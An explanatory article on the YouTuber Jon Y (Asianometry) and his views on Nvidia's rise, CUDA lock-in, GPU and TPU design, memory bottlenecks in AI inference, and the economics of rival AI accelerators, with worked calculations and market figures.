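# Jon Y (Asianometry) on Nvidia, GPUs and the economics of AI accelerators

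## Who Jon Y is and what an AI accelerator does

Jon Y makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel and newsletter of narrated video essays on business, economics and the history of technology. He is best known for his work on semiconductors, which covers the companies that design chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. Some of that work is about Nvidia, the American company whose chips most large AI models run on, and its rivals. These chips are called AI accelerators, a term for any chip used mainly to train or run neural networks. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw video games. Other companies build custom chips only for AI.

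### The channel

Jon Y grew up in Southern California and worked in Silicon Valley for about ten years. Then he burnt out and took a job in Taiwan, where he expected to stay six months. He had been there eight years when he told the story in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* (January 2025), which gives his surname in full. On his channel, Asianometry, he goes by the initial and covers his face on camera.

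Jon Y started Asianometry in May 2017 as a travel diary for his mother, who had asked what he was doing over there. When he ran out of parks and statues to film, he turned to Chinese and Taiwanese history. Commenters then told him to rename the channel "Chinanometry", so he moved on to the rest of Asia. He began covering chips early, partly because nobody living in Taiwan can overlook TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes the world's most advanced ones, and partly because his father designs analog chips. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that for the first three years he was pleased to get 200 views. For most of the channel's life he also held a full-time job and ran a textile business.

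In January 2025 Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the business of technology, added Asianometry to its paid bundle, Stratechery Plus. The channel then had more than 768,000 subscribers. By 20 August 2026 it had 957,000, with 713 videos and 149.9 million views, according to OutlierKit's *Asianometry YouTube channel analysis*. When Asianometry joined the bundle, Jon Y wrote in *An Interview with Stratechery; A New Start* that he had posted transcripts only sporadically, but that from then on paying subscribers would get each script on the day of the video. The videos would stay free. He also said the channel was officially becoming his full-time job.

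Nvidia takes up a small corner of all this. By the time of the bundle he had made 31 videos about TSMC alone and a 30-part course on semiconductors, alongside a dozen or so on desalination and others on Japanese whisky and zips. His most-watched video is about the failure of the Soviet computer, and his own favourite of 2024, he said in *Looking Back at 2024*, was about Japanese-American interpreters in the Second World War. He also told Thompson that Nvidia videos no longer do well for him, because everyone makes them. The pieces that bear on Nvidia and AI hardware are these:

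- *How Nvidia Won Graphics Cards* (2021), 17 October: the contest among more than thirty makers of PC graphics chips in the 1990s.
- *How Nvidia Won AI* (2022), 20 February: the sequel, on the turn from graphics to AI.
- *The Coming AI Chip Boom* (2022), 10 July: chips designed for neural networks from the start.
- *AI's Hardware Problem*, out by early August 2023.
- Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a podcast interview from August 2023 that draws on the last three videos.
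- *Is the AI Boom Real?*, from about early 2024.
- *The $600 Billion AI Chip Giant*, from about 2024: a history of Broadcom, which he ranks as the second-largest AI chip company.
- The interview with Dwarkesh Patel, 2024.
- *Nvidia's Unique History and Culture*, December 2024: his own interview with Tae Kim, author of the book *The Nvidia Way*.
- The Stratechery interview, January 2025.

Jon Y published both Nvidia histories before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Few people outside the industry cared about the field then, and he was explaining how the company had come to lead a promising one. His later comments on demand, shortages and spending come mostly from the interviews, where he speaks off the cuff.

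The 2024 conversation also needs some care because Jon Y shared it with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and does most of the talking. Patel's views are not Jon Y's. He sells data on chip shipments and data centres to the industry and was far more bullish than Jon Y about AI spending.

### How he works and what he says he does not know

He puts out two videos a week and writes both at the same time. He has a list of hundreds of ideas. Sometimes he picks a country, compares what it exports now with what it used to export, and makes a video about the change. One script can also lead to another, as when a script on how IBM lost the personal computer market led him to the collapse of Compaq. He researches mostly by reading, and he told Kim that he seldom does interviews.

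The typical result is a company history that starts a long way back. The Broadcom script opens with the company's present size, then goes back to 1999, when Hewlett-Packard split in two, and to 2005, when two private equity firms paid $2.65 billion for the chip division that became Broadcom. Dates and prices like these are the firmest part of his work because anyone can check them against the public record.

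Jon Y admits that it is harder to find out how chips are made. Companies guard their methods, and he says the industry has been closed since the 1970s, with much of the skill passed from master to apprentice. He told Dwarkesh Patel that a leading specialist in etching (the step that cuts a pattern into the chip) had praised his grasp of lithography (the step that prints the pattern), while lithography specialists praised his work on packaging. "In some ways, nobody knows the whole stack," he said. He added that sitting next to Dylan Patel made him feel like a fraud.

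Some of this is modesty, but the gaps in his knowledge are real, and he usually acknowledges them. When Thompson asked what had gone wrong with Intel's 10-nanometre process, he answered that outsiders do not really know. He knew that TSMC insiders consider Applied Materials, like the lithography company ASML, a supplier without a substitute, but nobody had told him why. He wrote "Messed up" under *Is the AI Boom Real?* when he corrected his count of the generations of Google's AI chip.

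His spoken figures are less reliable than his histories. He told Hear This Idea that he believed about 70% of the energy a microchip uses goes into making it and 30% into running it. That could be right for a phone chip, which sits idle for most of the day, but it is very hard to believe for an accelerator that runs near full power in a data centre for years.

### Logic, memory and a million sums at once

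The two broad kinds of chip are logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data. A computer's memory holds the program and the data (for AI, the model itself), and the processor fetches what it needs, multiplies or adds, and sends the result back. Factories make both kinds with similar equipment, but the memory business is more repetitive and rewards scale more. Jon Y says this is how Samsung used its money to win so much of the market.

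The main logic chip in a personal computer is the central processing unit, or CPU. For decades Intel made CPUs faster by raising the clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes each second. In the early 2000s that stopped working. Intel began to divide its chips into several cores that work side by side, and programmers had to rewrite their software to use them. Jon Y told the podcast Hear This Idea that a CPU now has perhaps 16, 20 or 50 cores. A GPU has thousands of much simpler cores.

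More cores speed up a job only if it can be split into independent pieces. If every step needs the result of the previous one, a thousand cores are almost no faster than one. The calculations in a neural network split very well.

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer holds a grid of numbers called weights. The layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the products to get a new list. With 1,000 numbers in and 1,000 out, the weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Suppose the network is working on 1,000 words of text together, each word represented by 1,000 numbers. The text is then a second 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, and the layer's job is to multiply the two. If A is the text and B the weights, the result in row *i* and column *j* is

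c(i, j) = a(i, 1) × b(1, j) + a(i, 2) × b(2, j) + … + a(i, 1000) × b(1000, j)

That is 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions for one result, or a billion multiplications for all million results. No result depends on another, so they can be computed at the same time. Twenty CPU cores would each compute 50,000 results, while 10,000 GPU cores would each compute 100. The real speedup is still very large, but well short of 500-fold, because a CPU core runs faster than a GPU core and can do several multiplications at a time.

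Nvidia's GPU cores work in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together on different numbers. Jon Y describes each core as an independent unit, which is a reasonable first approximation but slightly wrong for GPUs. Working in groups doesn't slow down matrix multiplication, because every result is calculated with the same steps. It greatly slows down programs with many if-then choices, so a computer still needs a CPU.

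Jon Y himself says the arithmetic is dull. As he recalled it, a Google paper on the company's own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), showed that the chip mostly multiplies and adds. He compared it to a Bitcoin miner repeating one operation. A GPU also has graphics circuits that a neural network doesn't use, which leaves room for more specialised chips. *The Coming AI Chip Boom* starts from the premise that GPUs run neural networks well but were not designed for them.

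### Why memory is the hard part

Asked in 2023 what held AI chips back, Jon Y named memory and could think of little else. The same example supports his answer. The two matrices contain two million numbers, and each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. A chip that can keep the numbers close to its cores fetches each one once. A chip that went back to separate memory for every multiplication would make two billion fetches, each taking time and power. The Hear This Idea hosts quoted a figure from one of his videos, that getting data from off the chip takes about 200 times as much energy as the calculation. Dylan Patel, who has better data, similarly said that the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, uses the vast majority of its power to move data around.

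Designers can fit only a little memory on the logic chip. Jon Y's dream chip would hold an entire model next to the circuits that use it. He thought it would probably cost too much, and models were growing too fast for it. The practical compromise is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. When his conversation with Dwarkesh Patel turned to where a founder should start a hardware company, Jon Y picked memory again.

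How much the delay matters depends on what the accelerator is doing. Training creates the model by running examples through the network, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating this many times. The system processes many examples together, so it uses each weight many times per fetch. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before. For a single user, the layer in the example multiplies its million weights by one list of 1,000 numbers for each token. It uses each fetched weight only once, so the cores are idle most of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users in one batch.

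Jon Y expected inference to become the larger cost once AI products reached hundreds of millions of people, assuming companies could find that many customers.

### Who designs a chip and who makes it

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory to make them. Instead, it hires a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC is the foundry for Nvidia's AI chips. Jon Y compares a foundry to a restaurant that cooks from the customer's recipe.

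Making a chip takes many steps. The foundry lays a thin film of material on a disc of silicon, coats it with a light-sensitive liquid, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern in, and repeats the process for the next layer. Jon Y told Stratechery he had heard that N3, one of TSMC's recent process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology), takes 700 or 800 steps, and that its successor, N2, takes about 20% more. These node names once referred to a distance in nanometres but are now marketing. Almost every step has to work nearly every time, or too few good chips come out.

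TSMC buys its machines and chemicals, largely from Dutch, American and Japanese suppliers, and its skill lies in making them work together. He said even a senior manager in its lithography section may have no idea how the lithography machine works inside.

This division of labour helps newcomers. Jon Y told Hear This Idea that a start-up with a chip design and around $200 million can have TSMC make the chip on the same process as Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. TSMC develops its newest processes with its biggest customers and takes about a year to open them to others. Still, if a rival can hire the same factory, the factory can't be what keeps Nvidia ahead. In 2023 he attributed Nvidia's lead to CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programs already depended on.

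## Nvidia, from graphics cards to CUDA

Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, thirteen years after its founding, and Jon Y covers the periods before and after in separate videos. *How Nvidia Won Graphics Cards* begins in 1995, when more than thirty companies were competing to make the best graphics chip for the personal computer. Six years later only three were left, and Nvidia was clearly ahead. When the video came out in October 2021, Nvidia was the 15th largest company in the world, worth half a trillion dollars, and wanted to buy the chip designer ARM for $40 billion. It dropped the bid four months later, after regulators objected.

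### From thirty rivals to three

Jon Y describes the Nvidia of the 1990s as a little start-up that came from behind, and it nearly failed. Its first chip, the NV1, built pictures from four-sided patches. Microsoft then chose triangles for Direct3D, its standard set of graphics commands for Windows, and the NV1 flopped. By then Nvidia was designing a chip for the games company Sega that also used four-sided patches. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026. He recalls in *Nvidia*, a podcast by the Nvidia investor Sequoia Capital, that the company would go out of business if it finished the Sega project, and sooner if it didn't. Nvidia's last chance was the Riva 128 of 1997, which drew triangles and sold well.

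Common standards helped thin out the field. In 1996 each maker's 3D chip had its own commands, so a game written for one card gained nothing from another. 3dfx, which soon led the market, had a command set, Glide, that worked only on its own cards. As games moved to Direct3D and the open standard OpenGL, buyers could pick whichever card ran them fastest, and a company that kept bringing out faster chips could take the lead. Nvidia did this, and bought most of what was left of 3dfx at the end of 2000. Tae Kim, author of *The Nvidia Way*, described Huang's focus on speed as a key factor in the company's rise when he talked to Walt Hickey in *Nvidia's rise to the top*.

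Nvidia won its first market partly because software stopped tying customers to the leader's chips. In AI, Nvidia has been the leader, and software has tied customers to its chips.

### From graphics card to general computer

Early 3D cards used a separate fixed circuit for each step of drawing an image. One placed the triangles, another trimmed those that ran off the screen, and another coloured the pixels. Each circuit could do only its own step. Asianometry's sequel, *How Nvidia Won AI*, describes the change from these fixed circuits to programmable cores. Viewers pointed out some errors in the video. Jon Y dated the GeForce 256, which Nvidia marketed as the world's first GPU, to 1996 instead of 1999. He also said the fixed circuits had gone entirely, but GPUs still have a few, such as those that look up surface textures.

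His outline is right, though. In 2006 Nvidia replaced its separate units with a single kind of core, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). CUDA let programmers use those cores for work other than graphics.

Nvidia put CUDA into ordinary gaming cards, and Huang has said that the extra cost used up the company's entire gross profit. Early users simulated molecules and fluids, priced financial products or reconstructed MRI scans. Nvidia worked closely with researchers, and a viewer of the video, citing his professor, said it gave some laboratories their cards. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming cards with hand-written CUDA code. Its error rate in the field's main contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and other research groups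 soon switched to GPUs.

Jon Y told Hear This Idea that Nvidia had moved from graphics to parallel computing in general, and he doesn't believe anyone foresaw the fit with neural networks. The Chip Letter's *Sustaining Nvidia's Long Game* considers a similar view, that Huang created his own luck but it was still luck. That seems about right. Nvidia spent years making a cheap parallel computer available to students and scientists, and when some of them found an enormous use for it, their code was already in CUDA.

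Jon Y also said in the video that Nvidia's data-centre sales were rapidly catching up with its gaming sales. Data-centre sales overtook gaming that spring and are now about 93% of revenue.

### The company's culture

In his interview with Kim, *Nvidia's Unique History and Culture*, Jon Y called *The Nvidia Way* "hands-down the best history on Nvidia's rise" and the culture it describes "astounding". Kim told him he had bought Nvidia's cards for thirty years and had once invested in the company at a hedge fund, so he writes as an admirer. He also said that when a publisher suggested the book in May 2023, he searched Amazon and found no books about Nvidia.

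Kim told Marketplace (2024) that Nvidia's defining characteristic is its work culture, not its technology. Metacast's *How Jensen Huang Outpaces Tech Giants w/ Tae Kim* (2024) describes that culture as relentless work, attention to talent, fast execution and little office politics. Kim's thesis is hard to test, because plenty of companies that failed also worked hard, and anyone who writes about a company after it has succeeded will tend to attribute the success to its virtues.

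Kim compares Nvidia to a Formula 1 car built around Huang, an image that Ben Thompson put to Huang in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*. On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director, and Nvidia said that he was leaving immediately. His departure is a better test of how much the company depends on him, but it has only just begun. Nvidia's latest results cover a quarter that ended in October, so they don't yet show how the company performs without him.

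### How CUDA works

A CUDA program runs partly on the CPU and partly on the GPU. The CPU copies data into the GPU's memory, starts a function called a kernel there, and copies the result back. The kernel describes the work of one thread, a single stream of instructions, and the GPU runs it in thousands or millions of threads.

Take again the multiplication of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. It has a million results, so the simplest plan is one thread for each. The programmer groups the threads into blocks of, say, 16 by 16. Sixty-two blocks would cover only 992 rows, so the job needs 63 in each direction, or 3,969 blocks with 1,016,064 threads in all. Counting from zero, each thread works out which result is its own:

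row = block row × 16 + thread row

column = block column × 16 + thread column

A thread that falls outside the matrix stops. Every other thread does 1,000 multiplications and additions and stores one number. The hardware assigns blocks to whichever groups of cores are free, so the same program runs on a small GPU or a large one.

This kernel is correct but slow, because its threads request two billion numbers from memory. In a faster version, each block copies a 16 by 16 tile of each matrix into a small memory beside its cores and uses every number 16 times before moving on to the next tile. This cuts the requests to about 125 million.

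An expert would go further and use Tensor Cores, circuits for multiplying small matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The first ones did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Later ones handle larger matrices and lower-precision numbers, down to four bits each, so programmers often have to rewrite the fastest kernel for one generation to get the best speed from the next.

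Nvidia does much of that rewriting and packages the results as libraries. Its cuBLAS library multiplies matrices, cuDNN covers the common operations of neural networks, and NCCL passes data between GPUs. Other libraries serve other industries. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that algorithms designed for CPUs work badly on GPUs, so Nvidia had to rework them, which made them 10 to 100 times faster.

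Few AI researchers wanted to write kernels by hand as the AlexNet team had, so most came to use frameworks such as PyTorch, in which one line of Python defines a layer of a network. If the data is on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls cuBLAS or cuDNN to do the computation, so most people who build AI models depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code.

### What a customer must redo to leave

A program that uses only common PyTorch operations can move to another maker's chip fairly easily if the maker has written its own version of each operation. Other code is harder to move because engineers have to rewrite any custom kernels for a different arrangement of cores and memory, and adapt the code that splits a model across thousands of chips to a different network.

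Then they have to test it all. Computers round off as they add, so two chips that add the same 1,000 numbers in different orders get slightly different totals. The difference is usually harmless, but if a training run goes wrong after three weeks, someone has to find out whether rounding, a bug in the new chip's software or a mistake in the model caused it.

Huang uses the same point to defend CUDA. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that developers want to be able to trust the computer, and that on CUDA a fault is more likely to be in their own code than in Nvidia's. He admitted that Nvidia still has lots of bugs. He also cited the installed base of several hundred million Nvidia GPUs, which are in every major cloud, because developers want their software to run on as many machines as possible.

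### "Almost like Windows"

That second argument is close to one Jon Y made in 2023. He told Hear This Idea that Nvidia's advantage came from adoption rather than from its hardware "being simply better". He called this "a social advantage" that competitors struggle to break into, and said it was "almost like Windows".

The comparison with Windows works well for a university group or an ordinary company. People bought Windows computers because the programs they wanted ran on Windows, and programmers wrote for Windows because that was where the buyers were, so nobody gained much by switching alone.

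It works much less well for Nvidia's largest customers. Microsoft sold Windows to millions of people who could not rewrite their programs, but Nvidia gets about half its revenue from a few hyperscalers, which can. Rewriting is mostly a one-off cost, while the savings grow with the number of chips. Suppose that leaving costs $100 million in engineers' time and that a rival's chips are 20% cheaper. A buyer who spends $2 million a year on chips would save only $400,000 a year and should stay, while one who spends $10 billion would save $2 billion and should leave. To recover the cost within a year, a buyer would have to be spending at least $500 million a year on chips.

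Nvidia's prices leave room for savings of that size. With a gross margin of about 75%, it spends about $25 to make something it sells for $100. A rival with the same costs could charge $50 and still keep about half as gross profit.

Jon Y reasoned this way in the same interview when he said that a large AI company should buy its own hardware, because renting it from Amazon means "margin going to Andy Jassy", Amazon's chief executive. The same argument applies to margin that goes to Nvidia.

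Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on this. He said that five hyperscalers supplied 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and that they write their own kernels anyway to get the last 5% of performance. OpenAI, which runs on Nvidia's GPUs, uses Triton, a language in which the programmer describes the work for a whole tile of the matrix and the compiler arranges the threads. Triton can also produce code for other makers' chips.

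Huang replied that Nvidia contributes heavily to Triton. That helps keep Triton fast on Nvidia's GPUs, but a kernel written in Triton is still easier to move to other chips than one written in CUDA. He was more convincing when he argued that AI is not only matrix multiplication. Researchers keep inventing new kinds of network, and they can try them sooner on a chip that runs any program.

Frameworks sit on top of CUDA and make developers less dependent on it, much as web browsers made them less dependent on Windows. The programmer Simon Willison describes a 2026 package from Apple that translates existing PyTorch models, operation by operation, to run on Apple's hardware. This helps people who want to run a finished model on a phone or laptop, but does little for anyone training a large one. Willison also notes that the bigger models behind Apple's new assistant, which are versions of Google's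 Gemini, run on Nvidia hardware in Google's cloud. Google makes its own accelerator but evidently still uses Nvidia's for some work.

Coding agents may matter more than either. They are unusually well suited to porting kernels, because they can check the new version's output against the old one's and time both to see which is faster. If an agent cuts the cost of leaving in the example from $100 million to $10 million, the break-even point falls to $50 million a year, a threshold many more customers would meet. Nvidia benefits from agents too. Huang told Stratechery that all its software engineers use them and that many had not written a line of code in a while. But agents probably help Nvidia's challengers more, because its advantage consists of twenty years of accumulated programming, which agents make cheaper to reproduce.

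### How much of the lead is hardware

Jon Y's claim about adoption would be weak if Nvidia's chips were far ahead. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the chips' progress from the mid-2000s to 2025. The speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, grew about 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Release prices doubled roughly every five years, so buyers got far more arithmetic for their money.

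The same study found that AMD and Intel have nevertheless narrowed the gap, though not by enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance. This supports Jon Y's argument, because Nvidia should have lost more of the market as the gap shrank if customers bought on the speed of single chips alone. The study does not measure CUDA, but describes it as generally as important as the hardware.

Large models, however, run on many GPUs rather than one. These GPUs must constantly exchange partial results, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia's NVLink now connects 72 GPUs so that they work almost as one machine. Huang told Stratechery that this took "backbreaking work" and would not have been possible at such a scale without technology from Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020. Jon Y mentioned connection speed in 2023 as a way to improve AI hardware, but he did not count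 it as part of Nvidia's lead.

Huang says Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell generation is up to 50 times more energy-efficient than its 2022 Hopper generation. Two years of progress at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured would make a chip only about 2.6 times faster. The two figures measure different things, and Huang's is probably a favourable case. He credits most of the gain to changing the models, network and software together. If he is right, Nvidia's lead can't be neatly divided between CUDA and hardware, because CUDA lets Nvidia's engineers use the hardware in new ways.

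Dylan Patel, Jon Y's partner in the 2024 conversation, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, arguing that the "CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA. Developers shape a model to fit a particular chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, designed parts of its model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. Even if a customer rewrites every kernel, such a model can still run badly on other chips. Nvidia has also reserved a great deal of manufacturing capacity and memory, which rivals need too.

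### "Okay for now"

Jon Y said in August 2023 that he had heard many people predict that competitors would eventually break through, but that "it really does feel like NVIDIA is okay for now". Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that had just ended was $13.5 billion. It then grew far more than "okay" suggested, reaching $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier. Net income that quarter was $65.3 billion, and gross margin was 74.8%, slightly higher than the year before.

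These results don't prove that the moat still works, because demand for accelerators has exceeded supply. In a shortage, a seller can charge high prices even without lock-in.

Stratechery's *Nvidia* explains that the company now reports its sales to hyperscalers separately from its sales to other customers. According to the article, Nvidia provides the whole system to these other customers but is fighting to avoid becoming a replaceable supplier to the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the latest quarter and the others bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the others nearly tripled in a year, while the same figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%.

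This pattern fits the view that the Windows comparison holds for most customers but not for the largest. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the second group includes specialist cloud companies that rent GPUs to some of the same large AI developers, and because Nvidia has helped to finance some of its customers.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% in the next quarter. The drop might be the first sign of pressure on prices, or only the cost of starting to produce a new generation of chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models and the maker of a popular library for running them. Many developers choose a model there before they consider which chip to run it on.

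## Rival chips from start-ups, Google and Broadcom

CUDA makes it expensive to leave Nvidia, but a chip that is cheap or fast enough could still justify switching. Jon Y discussed this possibility in *The Coming AI Chip Boom* in July 2022. Nvidia had not designed GPUs specifically for neural networks, so a company that builds a chip only for neural networks should be able to do better.

Investors had already been funding rival chips for six years. Google announced its TPU in May 2016, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the rush of investment that followed. Venture capitalists put $1.5 billion into 45 chip start-ups within 18 months, and later about $3 billion a year into more than 100. Intel spent billions of dollars on two of the start-ups within four months of Google's announcement.

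### Fixed costs

Jon Y told Hear This Idea in 2023 that there was almost no easier way into the industry, because a start-up with about $200 million can use the same factory as Nvidia. He said the hard part was finding a use for the chip. A founder needs something that the big companies don't have and that their existing business prevents them from copying, and it has to sell in large enough numbers to cover the fixed costs. When the hosts asked whether inference might get its own kind of chip, he said it was possible if someone had a use "worth giving TSMC a billion dollars".

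Suppose, for illustration only, that an accelerator and its software cost $500 million to develop, and that each chip then saves its owner $10,000 compared with buying a GPU.

chips needed to break even = $500,000,000 ÷ $10,000 = 50,000

A saving of that size is plausible. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's release price as $34,000, and at a gross margin of 75% each one would cost Nvidia about $8,500 to make. But a company that needs 5,000 chips would lose $450 million on the project, while one that needs a million would come out $9.5 billion ahead. The company would also have to recover its development costs again with each generation, because an accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and install, and Nvidia will have released something faster by then.

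These figures understate the difficulty for a start-up, which has to pass part of the saving on to its customers to give them a reason to switch. If it keeps $5,000 of the $10,000, it must sell 100,000 chips to buyers whose programs depend on CUDA. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip keeps the whole saving and knows in advance how many it will need.

### The memory bottleneck

Jon Y's main worry about AI hardware in *AI's Hardware Problem* and the 2023 interview was memory. Designers can put fast memory, called static RAM or SRAM, right beside the circuits that calculate, but he explained that they must make it with a process meant for logic and that it takes up a lot of room. SRAM normally needs six transistors to store one bit, while the DRAM in separate memory chips needs one transistor and a capacitor. A large model therefore has to be stored outside the processor.

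Take a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for its weights), each stored in one byte, so that the whole model occupies 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. To produce one token for one user, it must read every weight:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 21 milliseconds

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations. The H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion a second on numbers of this size:

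140 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion per second = 0.07 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. The user gets at most 48 tokens a second, and a chip with twice as many of these circuits would be no faster.

Batching helps because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for many users. With 100 users, it still spends 21 milliseconds reading weights, and the arithmetic rises to 7 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the chip produces about 4,800 tokens a second in total, although each user still gets 48. On these figures, the arithmetic would become the limit at around 300 users.

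In practice the memory fills up first. For each conversation, a language model stores intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Users can share the model's weights, but each conversation generally needs its own cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes about 0.66 gigabytes, again at one byte per number. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and about 15 such conversations. This is one reason operators spread a model over several chips.

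Specialists largely agree with Jon Y about this. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) recommend that designers work on memory rather than arithmetic. They note that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The price of high-bandwidth memory also rose about 35% per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025.

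They qualify his answer in two ways. When a model reads a prompt, it handles all the tokens together, as in training, and arithmetic is often the limit. When a model runs on many chips, the chips send each other frequent small messages, and the delays add up. His answer, which named memory almost alone, was fair for a model on one chip but is less accurate for the much larger models that companies run now.

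### A whole model on one chip

Jon Y's dream chip would hold a whole model and use perhaps half a silicon wafer for memory. He called the idea "absolutely ridiculous", because models were outgrowing any such chip and it might never be profitable. The start-up Cerebras was already selling something close to it. A factory normally cuts a wafer into dozens of chips and throws away the faulty ones. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and routes signals around the faults. The result has more than 50 times the area of a very large ordinary chip. According to the podcast Semi Doped, about 900,000 of its million cores work.

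The current version holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21 petabytes a second, according to adlrocha's *Why AI Is Making Your RAM More Expensive*. That is about 6,000 times as fast as the H100 in the example. At that speed, reading the model's 70 gigabytes would take about three millionths of a second, but they don't fit in the SRAM. The model would fit if each weight were stored in four bits, though this might reduce its quality. The largest models are many times bigger and would need several wafers even then.

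His technical doubt was sound. Ma and Patterson say that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Cerebras and Groq, a start-up that took a similar approach with ordinary-sized chips, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

His commercial doubt has held up less well, because some customers will pay a lot for quick answers. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff. SemiAnalysis, which values the deal at $20 billion or more, admits that it had always disliked chips of this kind and changed its mind. Cerebras has since gone public at $185 a share, and needs to secure 750 megawatts of data-centre power by 2028 to serve OpenAI.

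Another company, Taalas, has gone further and wired a model permanently into the chip. Its HC1 runs an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama at 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. This is the closest yet to Jon Y's dream, though the model is small. A buyer who wants a different model needs a different chip, which is a serious drawback when developers replace their models every few months.

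### Computing with light

Jon Y made two videos on silicon photonics in 2022, including *Running Neural Networks on Meshes of Light*. Photonic chips can do arithmetic with light. A material that dims a beam to 40% of its brightness in effect multiplies a number by 0.4, and a detector that receives two beams adds them. A grid of such parts can multiply a whole matrix in one pass, with very little of the loss that occurs in electrical wires. Interest grew quickly after a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an optical neural network on a silicon chip in 2017, according to Quanta Magazine (2024).

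Jon Y liked the idea of optical chips but thought the technology immature. Silicon does not emit light, so the maker must either alter the silicon or bring in light from outside, and both add cost. Optical chips also have to compete with ordinary chips, into which TSMC keeps packing more transistors.

His caution still looks right, because the accelerators that data centres buy in large numbers do their arithmetic electronically. Laboratories continue to make progress, though. Precision with Light describes a group in Heidelberg that multiplies matrices using only the brightness of light beams. Most earlier designs needed the beams' waves to be exactly aligned, which is harder to control.

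Light has been much more successful at carrying data. Gazettabyte's *Using light to connect an AI processor’s cores* explains how the start-up Lightelligence uses it to connect the cores of a processor that calculates electronically. Google links its TPUs in blocks of 64 through switches that steer beams with tiny mirrors, so it can replace a broken block without touching a cable. Broadcom is expanding its factories for lasers and indium phosphide, a material that does emit light. The extra cost Jon Y worried about is evidently worthwhile when data has to travel across a room.

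### What a TPU leaves out

Google made its own chip for the kind of use that Jon Y told start-ups to look for. According to SemiAnalysis, the company calculated in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centres to offer AI at any scale. The first TPU only ran models that had already been trained. Google says it did so with 30 times the performance per watt of GPUs at the time.

A TPU has no graphics circuits and lacks a GPU's thousands of small cores. The versions for training have two large cores instead. A GPU's caches automatically keep recently used data close by, whereas a TPU relies on the compiler, the software that translates the program for the chip, to plan every movement of data in advance. A new TPU doesn't have to run programs compiled for an old one, because Google can compile them again.

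A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a grid called a systolic array. In the second TPU, from 2017, the grid had 128 by 128 simple units, each holding one weight. Numbers enter at one edge and move along by one unit per clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the arriving number by its weight, adds the result to a running total, and passes the number and the total on to neighbouring units. A number fetched once is therefore used in 128 multiplications, and a full grid does 16,384 multiplications per cycle.

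When asked in 2023 to compare the two kinds of chip, Jon Y said they were "not all that different" in some ways, which weakens the premise of his 2022 video. By 2022, Nvidia had been designing its GPUs partly for neural networks for years, having added Tensor Cores in 2017. Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, has eight stacks of the same generation of high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's Blackwell and is also limited by memory bandwidth. It would take a little under 10 milliseconds to read the 70-gigabyte model from memory, but only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Much of Google's saving probably comes from not paying Nvidia's margin.

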